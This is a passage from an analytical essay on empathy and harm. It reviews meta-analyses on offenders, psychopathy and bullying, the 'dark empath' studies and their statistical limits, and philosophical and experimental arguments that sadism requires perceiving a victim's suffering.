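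Critics also object that an overall score lumps cognitive and affective empathy together. Separating them doesn't produce the pattern one would expect from Blair's theory. *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014), a meta-analysis of 38 studies with 6,631 participants, found a larger gap between offenders and other people in cognitive empathy (0.43 standard deviations) than in affective empathy (0.19). *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 477 records covering 142,692 people, found similar deficits in antisocial groups, 0.43 in cognitive and 0.11 in affective empathy. In samples with more psychopathic traits, the deficit was larger in affective empathy (0.40) than in cognitive empathy (0.22). That second result is partly circular, because psychopathy is defined by traits such as callousness,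 and the standard interview for diagnosing it includes an item on lack of empathy.

The typical offender is worse at understanding feelings than at sharing them. One explanation is that much aggression begins with a misunderstanding. Aggressive children often mistake harmless behaviour for hostility, and a boy who sees that a classmate bumped into him by accident has no reason to hit back. Cognitive empathy would prevent this kind of harm, but it does not stop Paul, who understands Nora well enough. Studies of convicted offenders probably also include few people like Paul, because careful manipulators are less likely to end up in prison.

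Research on bullying supports the idea that some people hurt others without misreading them. *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates of the Six Bullying Roles*, by Imuta, Song and colleagues, combined 128 studies of 187,454 children and adolescents. Bullies and their followers scored slightly lower on affective and cognitive empathy (correlations of −0.11 to −0.22), but their ability to infer other people's mental states was about average. Researchers have at different times described bullies as socially skilled or socially inept, and these averages support neither description. The empathy and inference results are not quite comparable, though, because most studies measured empathy with questionnaires and inference with tests. Bullies may score low on the questionnaires because they don't bother to consider their victims' feelings, even though they could.

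### Escaping the victim's distress

If Paul dislikes Nora's tears only because they upset him, he can avoid seeing them. Suppose that blackmailing her over the weekend shifts is still worth 3 points to him, and that it causes him 4 points of discomfort face to face but only 1 by email. If he gives no weight to her welfare, he scores 3 − 4 = −1 in person and 3 − 1 = 2 by email, so he blackmails her by email. If he instead felt no discomfort but gave her welfare a weight of 0.6, he wouldn't blackmail her by either method, because it harms her by 6 points and he would score 3 − 0.6 × 6 = −0.6.

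Much ordinary cruelty takes place where the victim's face is out of sight. In *Empathy at the Heart of Darkness*, Heym, Firth and colleagues (2019) asked 301 people, most of them women, how often they excluded others, made malicious jokes about them or made them feel guilty. They then tested whether a lack of empathy explained why people with dark traits did more of this. Only the habit of imagining what others are feeling, which is part of cognitive empathy, explained some of the link. None of the three aspects of affective empathy did. This fits the idea that shared feeling mainly restrains people who can see their victims, but the evidence comes from a single survey in which respondents reported their own behaviour.

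Distress may even increase aggression. In *Are all types of empathy associated with lower aggression in athletes?*, Mahmoudi, Nakhostin-Ansari and colleagues (2022) surveyed 492 Iranian athletes and found that those who reported more personal distress also reported more aggression. The survey cannot show which came first, but the result fits the earlier finding that parents at high risk of abusing a child are more often distressed by an infant's crying. A parent who wants the crying to stop may comfort the child or hit it. According to *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents*, distress turns people's attention towards themselves and makes it harder to attend to others' needs.

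People can also learn to control their distress, which is often useful. A surgeon who flinched at every incision could not do the job. Simply Psychology's *Empathy, Sympathy, And Emotion Regulation*, a summary of a 2024 meta-analysis by Yavuz and colleagues, suggests that children who can manage the distress they catch from others are more able to feel sympathy, because the distress does not overwhelm them. But control helps only people who also have some concern for others. A debt collector who no longer minds hearing people cry may become more patient with them, or more ruthless if only his own discomfort was holding him back. In that case, he finds it easier to threaten people as he gets used to their fear.

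### Empathy that appears on request

The idea that some people can turn empathy on and off owes much to a brain-imaging study, *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013). Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched short films of two hands touching, for instance one stroking or hitting the other. According to Medical Xpress (2013), the researchers first asked participants to watch the films as they would watch a favourite film, then to watch them again and try to feel what one of the people was feeling. Finally, they did similar things to the participants' own hands, including slapping them, to find out which brain regions respond to first-hand experience.

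On the first viewing, these regions responded less strongly in the offenders. When the researchers asked everyone to feel with the actors, the gap shrank markedly. The offenders therefore seemed able to produce the response, but did so less readily when nobody asked them to.

This does not quite show that people with psychopathy turn their empathy on and off to suit the situation. When the University of Groningen (2013) announced the study, it said that question needed further research. Activity in a brain region is also only indirect evidence of feeling. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, point out that the offenders may have thought harder about the other person's pain without feeling any more of it.

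Shane and Groat therefore tested emotion in general. They showed 67 people on probation or parole unpleasant and neutral pictures, and asked them to watch naturally, to increase their emotional response, or to decrease it. The 15 people who scored highest on psychopathy responded less than the others when they just watched. When they tried to increase their emotion, activity rose in the relevant brain regions, as it did in the other groups, and they reported feeling more. This makes it more likely that people with psychopathy can produce real emotion on request. But the group was small, and participants who were good at guessing what the researchers wanted could have adjusted their ratings to match.

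If the finding is right, it changes Blair's account without refuting it. To learn not to hit, a child must react when the other child cries, and nobody on a playground tells him to empathize with his victim. A child who can react this way but seldom does would miss most of these lessons. As an adult, he would also have little reason to summon a feeling that gets in the way of what he wants. The Groningen researchers suggested that therapists could teach patients to use the empathy they already have, but this would help only if the patients had some reason to use it.

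A weak automatic response to others' distress doesn't make someone exploit them. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence of a similar pattern in autism, where responses can be relatively normal under instruction and abnormal without it. Autism does not involve the callousness that defines psychopathy, so something else must distinguish people who don't spontaneously share others' distress from people who exploit it.

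### When the goal outweighs the restraint

Someone can react to an unpleasant signal without stopping what they are doing. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* reports an experiment on whether people held back from acting in response to cues they had learned to associate with something unpleasant. Violent offenders with more psychopathic traits held back less, although their amygdalas reacted more strongly to such cues. The cues were not other people's distress, and the amygdala finding rests on a lenient statistical threshold. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with Blair's claim that the amygdala responds too weakly, and it suggests that people can fail to stop even when they do react.

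Whether sharing another's distress keeps someone from doing harm also depends on what he wants and how else he could get it. According to *The Psychopath*, Metapsychology's review of Blair's book on the subject, people with psychopathy use violence when they have no more acceptable way of achieving their ends, so intelligence and social position affect who becomes violent. A rich man who lacks this restraint, for example, may be able to get what he wants without violence.

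A strong motive can also outweigh concern. Even if Paul gives Nora's welfare a weight of 0.6, he would blackmail her if his own job depended on it. The blackmail would then be worth 8 points to him, and his score would be 8 − 3.6 = 4.4.

### How much shared feeling and concern each restrain

Affective empathy is at best a weak restraint on harm. It probably works best when the attacker is face to face with the victim, reacts to the distress without prompting and can't easily leave. None of these conditions holds for an online fraudster. Empathy's effect on planned manipulation is especially doubtful, because a manipulator can choose a method that keeps the victim calm until it is too late. Nora, for example, looks grateful, not frightened, when Paul suggests that she volunteer for his shifts.

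There is better reason to trust empathic concern than shared distress, since concern persists even when a person can look away. *Predicting youth aggression with empathy and callous unemotional traits* (Ritchie, Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) examined 192 results from young people and found that aggression had correlations of −0.06 to −0.26 with empathy, but 0.30 to 0.37 with callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and of care for others. A lack of concern predicts aggression better than a low empathy score, though some of the difference may arise because descriptions of callousness resemble descriptions of bad behaviour.

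The evidence that concern makes people help is stronger than the evidence that it stops them from doing harm. In Imuta and colleagues' analysis, defending victims correlated with both empathy and mind-reading (0.18 to 0.32 across the four measures), and these links were generally somewhat stronger than the one between bullying and low empathy. In Batson's experiment, most students who believed that Elaine was like them offered to take the shocks in her place, even though they expected the shocks to hurt. Nobody has shown that the same feeling would have stopped them from letting her be shocked if they had been earning money from it.

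## People who combine dark traits with high empathy

*The Dark Empath* (Heym, Kibowski and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "dark empath" for people who score high on both the dark triad and empathy questionnaires. The study sorted 991 people by their questionnaire answers and put 175 of them in this group. They reported far less aggression than people who had dark traits and little empathy, although popular articles have since presented dark empaths as the most dangerous people one can meet.

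### How latent profile analysis sorts people

A correlation sums up a whole sample in one number, so it can hide different kinds of people within the sample. Latent profile analysis is a statistical method for finding such groups. It assumes that the sample is a mixture of several hidden groups, each with its own average on every questionnaire score. It estimates the group sizes and averages that would make the observed scores most probable, then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group.

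Suppose that 80 per cent of people belong to a group that averages 2 on a scale of dark traits, that the other 20 per cent belong to a group that averages 4, and that scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 1. Someone who scores 3 is equally far from both averages, so her score favours neither group, and her chance of belonging to the darker one stays at 20 per cent. Someone who scores 4 is right at the darker group's average. But the lighter group is four times as large, and a bell curve two standard deviations from its centre still has 0.135 times its full height, so his chance of belonging to the darker group is only

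0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135) = 0.65

With several scores per person the sorting is usually more certain, but some people always fall near a border.

Researchers have to choose the number of groups themselves. They fit the model with one group, then two, then three, and compare the results. Extra groups always improve the fit, so researchers use information criteria, which penalize each added group, and a test of whether the latest group improved the fit by more than chance would. These methods often lead to different numbers of groups.

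Latent profile analysis can also report separate groups when people vary continuously. Taller people tend to be heavier, with no gap between small people and large ones, but the method would probably report one group of short, light people and another of tall, heavy ones.

### Four groups and their aggression

Heym and colleagues grouped people by eight scores. Three came from a 27-item questionnaire on the dark triad, and five came from a 31-item questionnaire on cognitive and affective empathy, with statements such as "I can tell when someone is masking their true emotions". Universities supplied many participants in two of the four online samples. The others were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who earned 50 cents each.

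Besides the dark empaths, the analysis produced a group with high dark traits and low empathy, which Heym and colleagues call the dark triad group. It also produced two groups with low dark traits, one with high empathy and one with average empathy. One of the four samples was the 301 people from their 2019 survey, whose answers about exclusion, malicious jokes and making others feel guilty covered the past twelve months.

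| Group | People in whole study | People asked about aggression | Social exclusion (minimum 10) | Malicious humour (minimum 9) | Guilt induction (minimum 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark triad (high dark traits, low empathy) | 128 | 17 | 26.4 | 23.9 | 17.5 |
| Dark empath (high dark traits, high empathy) | 175 | 31 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| Typical (low dark traits, average empathy) | 331 | 117 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
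| Empath (low dark traits, high empathy) | 357 | 136 | 14.2 | 11.8 | 8.3 |

Dark empaths scored much closer to typical people than to the dark triad group. They were about a fifth of the way from typical people to the dark triad group on guilt induction, and about a seventh on the other two scales. The difference between the two dark groups is large enough to be credible despite the small samples, since on guilt induction it is nearly four times its standard error. The difference between dark empaths and typical people is less certain. It was significant for guilt induction, but for malicious humour only before correction for multiple comparisons, and Heym and colleagues report no significant difference in social exclusion.

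Among people with low dark traits, empathy made almost no difference to guilt induction (8.3 against 8.4), but among people with high dark traits, those with more empathy scored 7 points lower. This fits the idea that empathy mainly restrains people who have some wish to hurt others. Heym and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, which they call controversial, and suggest that it may help explain why the overall correlation between empathy and aggression is so weak. Alternatively, people with low dark traits may score so close to the minimum that more empathy could hardly lower their scores.

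### Are dark empaths the most dangerous type?

Heym and Sumich (2022), the psychologists who named the dark empath, write in *Psychologists explain the hidden danger of “dark empaths”* that the traditional dark triad group is probably more dangerous. Their view and the aggression scores contradict the claim by theSkimm, a lifestyle publication, that the dark empath "might be the most dangerous personality type there is".

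Some popular accounts also describe dark empaths differently from the study. Well+Good's *The Dark Empath Personality Merges Empathy With Dark Triad Traits* portrays them as understanding other people's viewpoints without connecting with their feelings. But the dark empaths in the study scored higher than typical people on both cognitive and affective empathy. If their answers are accurate, they feel some of what their victims feel, which may be why they are less aggressive than people with dark traits and low empathy.

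The clinical psychologist Ramani Durvasula argues more convincingly in the same article that a dark empath may be more dangerous than a colder person because he can draw people closer and so do more harm. Heym and Sumich similarly argue that a dark empath's empathy and probable social skills make his dark side harder to spot. The aggression scores don't refute this, because the questionnaire measured how often people did certain things, not how much damage they did. Paul can hurt Nora more with one remark than a rude stranger could with ten, because she trusts him. Dark empaths also rated themselves as more extraverted than the other groups did, so they may have more opportunities to do harm.

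Dark empaths would have to do more damage per act, though, to make up for acting less often. On guilt induction, the dark triad group scored 11.5 points above the minimum and the dark empaths 4.3. If the number of incidents were proportional to those points, each incident involving a dark empath would have to do about 2.7 times as much harm for the two groups to be equally dangerous. This is only a rough guide, because scale points are not a count of incidents. But nobody has measured the harm per incident, so the claim that dark empaths are the most dangerous type is a guess that goes against the available figures.

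It is also unclear how common dark empaths are. BBC Science Focus' *How to spot 'dark empaths'* says about one person in five is expected to be one. Heym and colleagues give their share as 19.3 per cent, although 175 out of 991 is 17.7 per cent. But the share ranged from 10 to 27 per cent across the four samples, none of which was representative of the population.

### What the questionnaires leave open

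Heym and colleagues did not test how well anyone reads other people. Self-rated cognitive empathy is almost unrelated to performance on tests, so a dark empath may just be someone with dark traits who thinks he understands people. Narcissists are especially likely to think they do. Duradoni and colleagues note that when narcissists complete tasks as well as questionnaires, their performance is often only normal. In one of Heym and colleagues' samples, dark empaths scored higher on grandiosity than the dark triad group (5.1 against 4.2), though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

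Self-flattery can't be the whole explanation, because dark empaths in another sample judged themselves more harshly than typical people did. Another possibility is that some participants agree with almost any statement. Someone who rushes through a survey for 50 cents and mostly ticks "agree" will appear both manipulative and empathetic. The study has no obvious way to distinguish these people from real dark empaths.

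The aggression scores come from only 31 dark empaths and 17 people in the dark triad group. Of those 31 dark empaths, 26 were women, whereas most dark empaths in the whole study were men (100 of the 173 whose sex and age were known). Skilled manipulators also have reason to deny making people feel guilty, or may not notice that they do it, so the reported gap between the two dark groups could partly reflect how accurately people described themselves.

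The comparison also depends on the two dark groups being equally dark. Heym and colleagues checked this with longer questionnaires, and the groups' scores were very close. For example, both averaged 49.8 for the callous, uncaring side of psychopathy. But these questionnaires went to a different sample, recruited through Mechanical Turk. In the sample that reported its aggression, the dark empaths may have been less dark than the 17 people in the comparison group, which would make them less aggressive regardless of their empathy.

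The aggression scores come from the 2019 survey, so they are not new evidence. That survey had already linked indirect aggression to seldom imagining what others feel. How often people imagine this was also one of the eight scores later used to define the groups, so some difference in aggression between the dark empaths and the dark triad group was to be expected.

Finally, there may not be four groups. The test for an additional group favoured five, and the information criteria were still improving at six. Heym and colleagues set the five-group solution aside because its smallest group held only 1.8 per cent of the sample, about 18 people, too few for the later comparisons. That was sensible in practice, and the discarded group was not a variety of dark empath, since it had low psychopathy and narcissism. But fit could also keep improving with more groups if people varied smoothly and the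 analysis was dividing a continuous range into smaller and smaller parts.

### Dark empaths and partner violence

Dark empaths may do most of their damage to people who trust them, so it makes sense to study how they treat their partners. In *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence*, Galán, Gerber and colleagues (2026) surveyed 324 people, mostly women and mostly in Spain, recruited through a link shared on WhatsApp. They used latent profile analysis to group them by cognitive empathy, affective empathy and four dark traits, including everyday sadism, a tendency to enjoy hurting others or watching them suffer. They then compared how much violence towards partners each group reported.

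They also settled on four groups. One of them, the "dark cognitive empaths", contained 14 people, 12 of them women. They had high dark traits and high cognitive empathy, but their affective empathy was much less elevated. This makes them more like the cold manipulator described in magazines than Heym and colleagues' dark empaths are, so the two studies found slightly different types.

| Group | People | Online monitoring and control | Psychological violence | Physical violence |
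|---|---|---|---|---|
| High empathy, low dark traits | 56 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Average on both | 166 | 13.1 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Dark cognitive empaths | 14 | 19.6 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| High dark traits, low empathy | 88 | 15.4 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

The dark cognitive empaths scored highest for online monitoring and control, which includes checking when a partner was last online. Their score was significantly higher than those of the two groups without high dark traits, but not significantly higher than that of the dark group with low empathy. Galán and colleagues observed a difference of 4.3 points between the two dark groups. The published standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 8.9, so the true difference could be anything from zero to about twice that size.

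The dark groups differed even less offline. Their scores for psychological violence were almost identical, and the dark group with low empathy reported the most physical violence. Galán and colleagues write in their discussion that the dark cognitive empaths committed significantly more psychological violence than average people, but their own results show no significant difference. They rightly decline to interpret the scales for sexual violence and direct online aggression, because the answers within each scale were too inconsistent.

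One interpretation is that people who understand their partners know how to control them, and do not see the distress they cause when they act through a screen. Galán and colleagues call this plausible but note that they did not ask whether anyone deliberately used empathy to find a partner's weaknesses. But someone who reads people well has less reason to check his girlfriend's phone, because he may be able to tell from her voice that she is hiding something. Jealousy might explain the behaviour just as well, and the survey did not measure it.

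The existence of this small group is also uncertain. Heym and colleagues describe a common rule, which is to stop adding groups as soon as a new one fails to improve the fit significantly. In the Spanish data, the third group did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.26), so the rule would have left only two groups. Galán and colleagues kept four because the fourth group narrowly passed (p = 0.046) and one of the information criteria was best at four. The same rule would have given five groups in Heym and colleagues' data. The choice of four was defensible in both studies, but it depended partly on the researchers' judgement.

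Galán and colleagues also raise the possibility that teaching empathy to violent partners could make some of them better manipulators. This is a reasonable worry about training that only teaches people to take another's perspective. But in Heym and colleagues' data, people with dark traits were less aggressive if they had high empathy than if they had low empathy, which is, if anything, evidence against it. Neither study tested training, so neither settles the question.

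### How averages and subgroups can both be right

Research on the dark triad usually reports that people with dark traits lack empathy, which seems to leave no room for dark empaths. The fourteen studies that Shukla and Upadhyay combined, with 5,328 participants in all, gave these average correlations:

| Trait | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.13 |
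| Machiavellianism | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| Psychopathy | −0.23 | −0.35 |

All three traits are associated with lower affective empathy, psychopathy most clearly. The links with cognitive empathy are weaker, and narcissists report about as much of it as anyone else. The meta-analysis probably overlaps with the work on dark empaths, since one of its fourteen studies surveyed 262 British women, the same number of women as in Heym and colleagues' sample of 301.

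The average correlation between dark traits and empathy can be negative even if there are many dark empaths, because the dark triad group's very low empathy pulls down the average for dark people as a whole. The group sizes in Heym and colleagues' study show this. Suppose we score empathy as −1 for the dark triad group, 0 for typical people and 1 for both high-empathy groups. The 303 people with high dark traits then average (175 − 128) / 303 = 0.16, while the other 688 average 357 / 688 = 0.52. The correlation is about −0.24, well within the range Shukla and Upadhyay found, even though more than half of the dark people are dark empaths. This scoring is crude, but the correlation stays negative unless typical people score almost as low on empathy as the dark triad group.

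Some people would be both somewhat callous and somewhat sensitive even if they did not form a distinct type. If psychopathy and affective empathy both follow a bell curve and correlate at −0.35, about 19 per cent of people will be above average on both, compared with 25 per cent if the two were unrelated. Only about 1.6 per cent would be in the top fifth on both, compared with 4 per cent if the traits were unrelated. How common dark empaths are therefore depends heavily on the cutoff used.

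Results also vary widely around these averages. The correlation between Machiavellianism and cognitive empathy was −0.19 in an Australian sample and 0.13 in a Serbian one. Shukla and Upadhyay calculated prediction intervals, the ranges in which a new study's result would probably fall. For psychopathy and cognitive empathy, the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.18, so a new study could easily find that people with psychopathic traits report much less cognitive empathy than others, or slightly more.

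Different proportions of dark empaths in each sample could produce such a spread. If one university had many and another had few, the correlations would differ even though each type of person was the same in both places. This is only a possibility, because the studies Shukla and Upadhyay compared did not sort people into groups. They found that the choice of questionnaire did not explain the differences. Culture, sex and the mix of students and older adults could also matter, but many of the studies did not report enough detail to check.

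Averages can also conceal differences between subtypes of a trait. Of the 23 studies that Duradoni and colleagues reviewed, only one separated grandiose narcissists, who are openly self-important, from vulnerable ones, who are defensive and sensitive to criticism. The correlation with cognitive empathy was −0.06 for grandiose narcissism and −0.17 for vulnerable narcissism. Combining all the dark traits into one score conceals even more. In the few studies that reported a correlation between cognitive empathy and a total dark triad score, it ranged from −0.24 to 0.44, because the total mixes traits that relate to empathy in different ways.

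### Has anyone found the same groups again?

Attempts to replicate the dark empath group have had mixed results. Heym and Sumich reported in 2022 that they were repeating their analysis with sadism added. Their unpublished results showed the original four groups and two more, neither with elevated dark traits. One had high affective and average cognitive empathy, and the other had low cognitive and average affective empathy. These results give the dark empath type some support, but they come from the team that proposed it, and the increase from four groups to six again suggests that the boundaries between groups are not very firm. Galán and colleagues' group of 14 comes closest to independent confirmation among these studies, but its members lack the high affective empathy of the original dark empaths.

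A third team looked at emotional intelligence, which overlaps with empathy, and found no separate group that combined it with dark traits. Rico-Bordera, Piqueras and colleagues (2025), in *The connection between dark traits and emotional intelligence*, ran two studies and found three groups in each. One had neither dark traits nor high emotional intelligence, one had dark traits, and one had high emotional intelligence and average narcissism. Two members of that team, Galán and David Pineda, later published the partner violence study, which did report a dark, perceptive profile.

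The results may conflict because emotional intelligence includes managing feelings as well as reading them, and an impulsive person could be good at one and bad at the other. Or who counts as a dark empath may depend on how people describe themselves in empathy questionnaires. A direct test would show people from all four of Heym and colleagues' groups the same films or photographs and compare how accurately they read the emotions in them. Heym and Sumich said in 2022 that they wanted to study how dark empaths process facial expressions. If dark empaths turned out to read faces no better than typical people, their distinguishing feature would be a high opinion of their own empathy.

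## Why sadism needs a sense of the victim's suffering

A blackmailer wants his victim's money or obedience, and would usually be just as content to get it without frightening anyone. A sadist, for whom *a* is negative in the earlier model, wants the suffering itself. Some philosophers have concluded that he needs a form of empathy, because nobody can enjoy suffering he is unaware of.

### The argument

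1. A sadist enjoys another person's suffering, and not merely something he gains by causing it.
2. To enjoy the suffering, he must represent it, which means that he must think of the other person as suffering.
3. To cause suffering reliably, and to prolong or increase it, he must represent it accurately.
4. A sadist who succeeds in making people suffer therefore needs cognitive empathy, at least towards his victims.

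Suppose Paul falsely tells Nora that she is going to lose her job. He enjoys the lie because he thinks it frightens her. If he thought she was hoping for a redundancy payment, it would give him no pleasure. If she takes the news calmly, he has to notice this and work out why before he can come up with something worse.

The German philosopher Max Scheler, in *The Nature of Sympathy*, distinguished understanding other people's feelings from pitying them. Pity presupposes knowing that the other person is in pain, so this knowledge doesn't come from pity, and a person can have it without feeling pity. Scheler thought that cruel people have this knowledge, and that their joy grows as they sense the victim's pain growing. He contrasted cruelty with brutality, in which someone senses another's feelings and disregards them. A person who treats a man like a log of wood isn't brutal in this sense,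 because he isn't aware of any feelings to disregard.

Martha Nussbaum describes two torturers in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001). One enjoys imagining his victim's pain, because he regards it as a great good for himself and thinks the victim's purposes don't matter. The other understands the pain but considers it neither good nor bad, like an interrogator who only wants a confession. Nussbaum says both have empathy. She compares empathy to a skilled actor's preparation, in which he imagines a character's situation from the inside but still knows that he is someone else. The sadist also has to know that the pain is not his own, since he would hardly enjoy it otherwise.

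### What the sadist enjoys

The first premise is the easiest to dispute, because a person who seems to enjoy suffering may enjoy something that comes with it. In *Of malice and envy*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume derives malice from the habit of judging things by comparison. If a man warms one hand and cools the other, the same water feels cold to the warm hand and hot to the cool one. Similarly, he writes, "The misery of another gives us a more lively idea of our happiness". On this account, Paul enjoys the security of his own job, which Nora's fear makes him notice. Hume later wrote that completely disinterested malice had perhaps never existed in anyone.

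A bully may also enjoy power, and value his victim's tears as proof that he has it. In a radio discussion summarised in Philosophy Talk's *The Psychology of Cruelty*, the psychologist Paul Bloom agreed with a caller that people can use cruelty to exercise control and demonstrate power. *The Problem of Moral Motivation* uses a similar idea to define sadism, classing a person who merely enjoys seeing others suffer as spiteful, and as a sadist only if he also enjoys being the one who makes them suffer.

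These explanations weaken the first premise, but the conclusion still holds. Someone who wants to feel lucky by comparison has to notice the other person's bad luck, and someone who wants proof of his power has to see whether his insults hurt. The explanations do affect how much such a person needs to know. A spiteful man can enjoy a newspaper report of a rival's bankruptcy without any skill at reading people, because the third premise applies only to those who cause the suffering themselves.

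### Cruelty as indifference

Thomas Hobbes had earlier described cruelty in almost the opposite way to Scheler. In *Leviathan* (1651), he defined it as contempt, or "little sense of the calamity of others", and attributed it to people's confidence in their own good fortune. He did not think anyone could take pleasure in other people's great harms without some further purpose.

The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen holds a modern version of this view. In *Zero Degrees of Empathy* (2011), he proposes replacing the idea of evil with eroded empathy, a state in which people attend only to their own interests and treat others as objects. This describes much harm well. A factory owner who locks the fire exits to prevent theft may never think about what it is like to burn, and a drunk driver is not trying to hurt anybody. Most people who do terrible things probably take no pleasure in them, so a theory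 that covered only sadists would miss most cruelty.

Baron-Cohen's theory allows for a sadist who understands his victim, because Baron-Cohen defines empathy as both identifying what others think or feel and responding with an appropriate emotion. A man who delights in someone's terror lacks the second part, however well he reads faces. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "empathy" means. The philosopher Charles Taliaferro makes a similar point on AskPhilosophers (2011), where he writes that a sadist has no empathy if the word implies caring, but might have a lot if it means only "feeling with" someone.

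The word "cruelty" is similarly ambiguous. Seneca used it for excessive harshness in punishing people, and called pleasure in torture savagery or even madness. Tom Regan, a philosopher who wrote about the treatment of animals, recognised both sadistic cruelty, in which a person enjoys the suffering, and brutal cruelty, in which the person is indifferent to it. Statman (2022), in *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for its Own Sake*, reserves the word for a disposition to delight in inflicting suffering, which he identifies with what psychologists call everyday sadism. Regan's usage is closer to ordinary speech, since most people would call the factory owner cruel. Hobbes denied that anyone enjoys harm for its own sake, but the experiments described below suggest that some people do.

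### A victim who only pretends to suffer

Suppose a colleague has warned Nora that Paul's story is a lie, and she plays along, turning pale, asking him to repeat it, and crying. Paul enjoys himself as much as if she had believed him. His pleasure therefore requires only that he believe she is suffering.

Hume makes a similar point about pity in *Of compassion*, where he notes that people can sympathise with feelings that nobody has. They blush for a man who makes a fool of himself without feeling ashamed, and they are especially moved by the murder of someone asleep, who felt no fear. They imagine the emotion that usually goes with such a situation and react to that. A sadist can make the same mistake and enjoy suffering that the victim does not feel.

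The lie scored 11 for the sadistic Paul in the earlier example because he expected to lose 1 point and Nora to lose 12. Once he has told it, his satisfaction depends on what he thinks has happened to her.

| Nora's reaction | Actual change in her welfare | Change Paul believes in | Paul's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened, and shows it | −12 | −12 | 11 |
| Frightened, but hides it | −12 | 0 | −1 |
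| Not frightened, but pretends to be | 0 | −12 | 11 |
| Not frightened, and shows it | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Paul's satisfaction depends on what he believes, but he probably still has a reason to care whether his belief is accurate. Most sadists presumably want their victims to really suffer, just as most people want their friends to really like them. Such a sadist would feel cheated if he found out that Nora had been acting. A sadist who wanted only the pleasant belief would be content with a good performance.

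Accuracy also matters because people being tormented have a reason to hide their suffering. If Nora keeps a straight face, a sadist who can't see through it may conclude that the lie has failed and give up. One who notices that she has stopped eating will carry on, so his skill at reading people makes his cruelty harder for her to escape.

How much skill a sadist needs depends on the kind of suffering. Everyone knows that a burn hurts, so a torturer with a hot iron needs almost no insight into his particular victim. Humiliation varies much more from person to person, and a joke that crushes Nora might amuse Tom. A sadist can also make his victim easier to read. *The Bad Things We Do because of Empathy* (Breithaupt, 2018) describes a "manipulative empathy" in which someone puts another person in a situation so that he will understand their emotional response. Paul doesn't have to guess from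 Nora's face what is wrong, because he told her the lie himself.

### Experiments on everyday sadism

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested whether people who score high on sadism questionnaires will hurt others when they gain nothing by it. In their first study, 71 people chose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring the pain of ice water. Those who chose killing dropped live pill bugs, with names such as Muffin and Tootsie, into a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching noise. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe.

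About 27 per cent of the participants chose to kill bugs, and they had the highest sadism scores. The link remained after the researchers controlled for the dark triad, fear of bugs and sensitivity to disgust. Sadistic people who killed bugs also reported more pleasure than sadistic people who chose another job. It is less clear that they enjoyed the bugs' suffering. Giving the bugs names may have made them seem more like victims, but a person could also like the noise of the grinder, or think that bugs feel nothing.

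In the second study, participants played a game in which they could blast loud noise at a human opponent who had done nothing to provoke them. People with any of several dark traits did so when it was easy, but only the sadists were willing to complete a boring task to earn the chance. Hobbes might reply that the sadists had some hidden end, such as feeling powerful, but they gained nothing else from it. The opponent was fictitious, as is usual in such games, so in both studies the sadists were like a Paul whose Nora is only pretending.

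*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 participants. Sadistic people were more aggressive towards both innocent targets and people who had provoked them, and general aggressiveness, impulsivity and other dark traits did not explain the difference. They felt better while being aggressive, and this pleasure depended on perceiving that their actions had made the target suffer.

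This is the best experimental support for the first two premises. It fits enjoyment of suffering better than enjoyment of noise, excitement or winning. But it is weaker evidence than directly manipulating what participants believed would have provided, because people who had enjoyed hitting out may have inferred afterwards that it must have hurt. The result also concerns perceived suffering, so it does not show whether sadists perceive suffering accurately, which is the subject of the third premise.

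### Whether understanding is enough

Cognitive empathy seems sufficient for sadism in principle. A football fan can delight in the opposing fans' misery without feeling any himself, and nothing obviously prevents a torturer from doing the same. *The Sadism Spectrum and How to Access It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats affective empathy as an obstacle, so that a sadist must lack it, sidestep it or turn it into its opposite to enjoy someone's pain.

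According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume thought sympathy turns the idea of another's feeling into a fainter version of the feeling itself. A spectator therefore finds someone else's pain painful in itself, but also pleasant in comparison with his own condition. If Hume is right, a sadist may well feel some of his victim's pain as well as recognize it, but enjoy the contrast more.

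Other theorists give shared feeling a larger role. Breithaupt suggests, without testing these ideas, that some people may confuse pain with pleasure, simply enjoy being moved, or enjoy the connection with another person even though that person is suffering. Baumeister and Campbell (1999), in *The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil*, propose a mechanism. When something upsets a person, the body restores its balance by producing an opposite, pleasant reaction, such as the elation that follows a frightening parachute jump. With repetition, the upset fades and the pleasant reaction grows stronger. Someone could therefore come to enjoy hurting people because their suffering at first distressed him.

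On that theory, a person who never felt any distress could not become a sadist by this route. But the mood results from Chester and colleagues do not fit the theory well. If the pleasure were a rebound from distress, sadists should feel better after an attack, but sadism was associated with a worse mood afterwards. Regret could explain that, or disappointment that the pleasure had ended.

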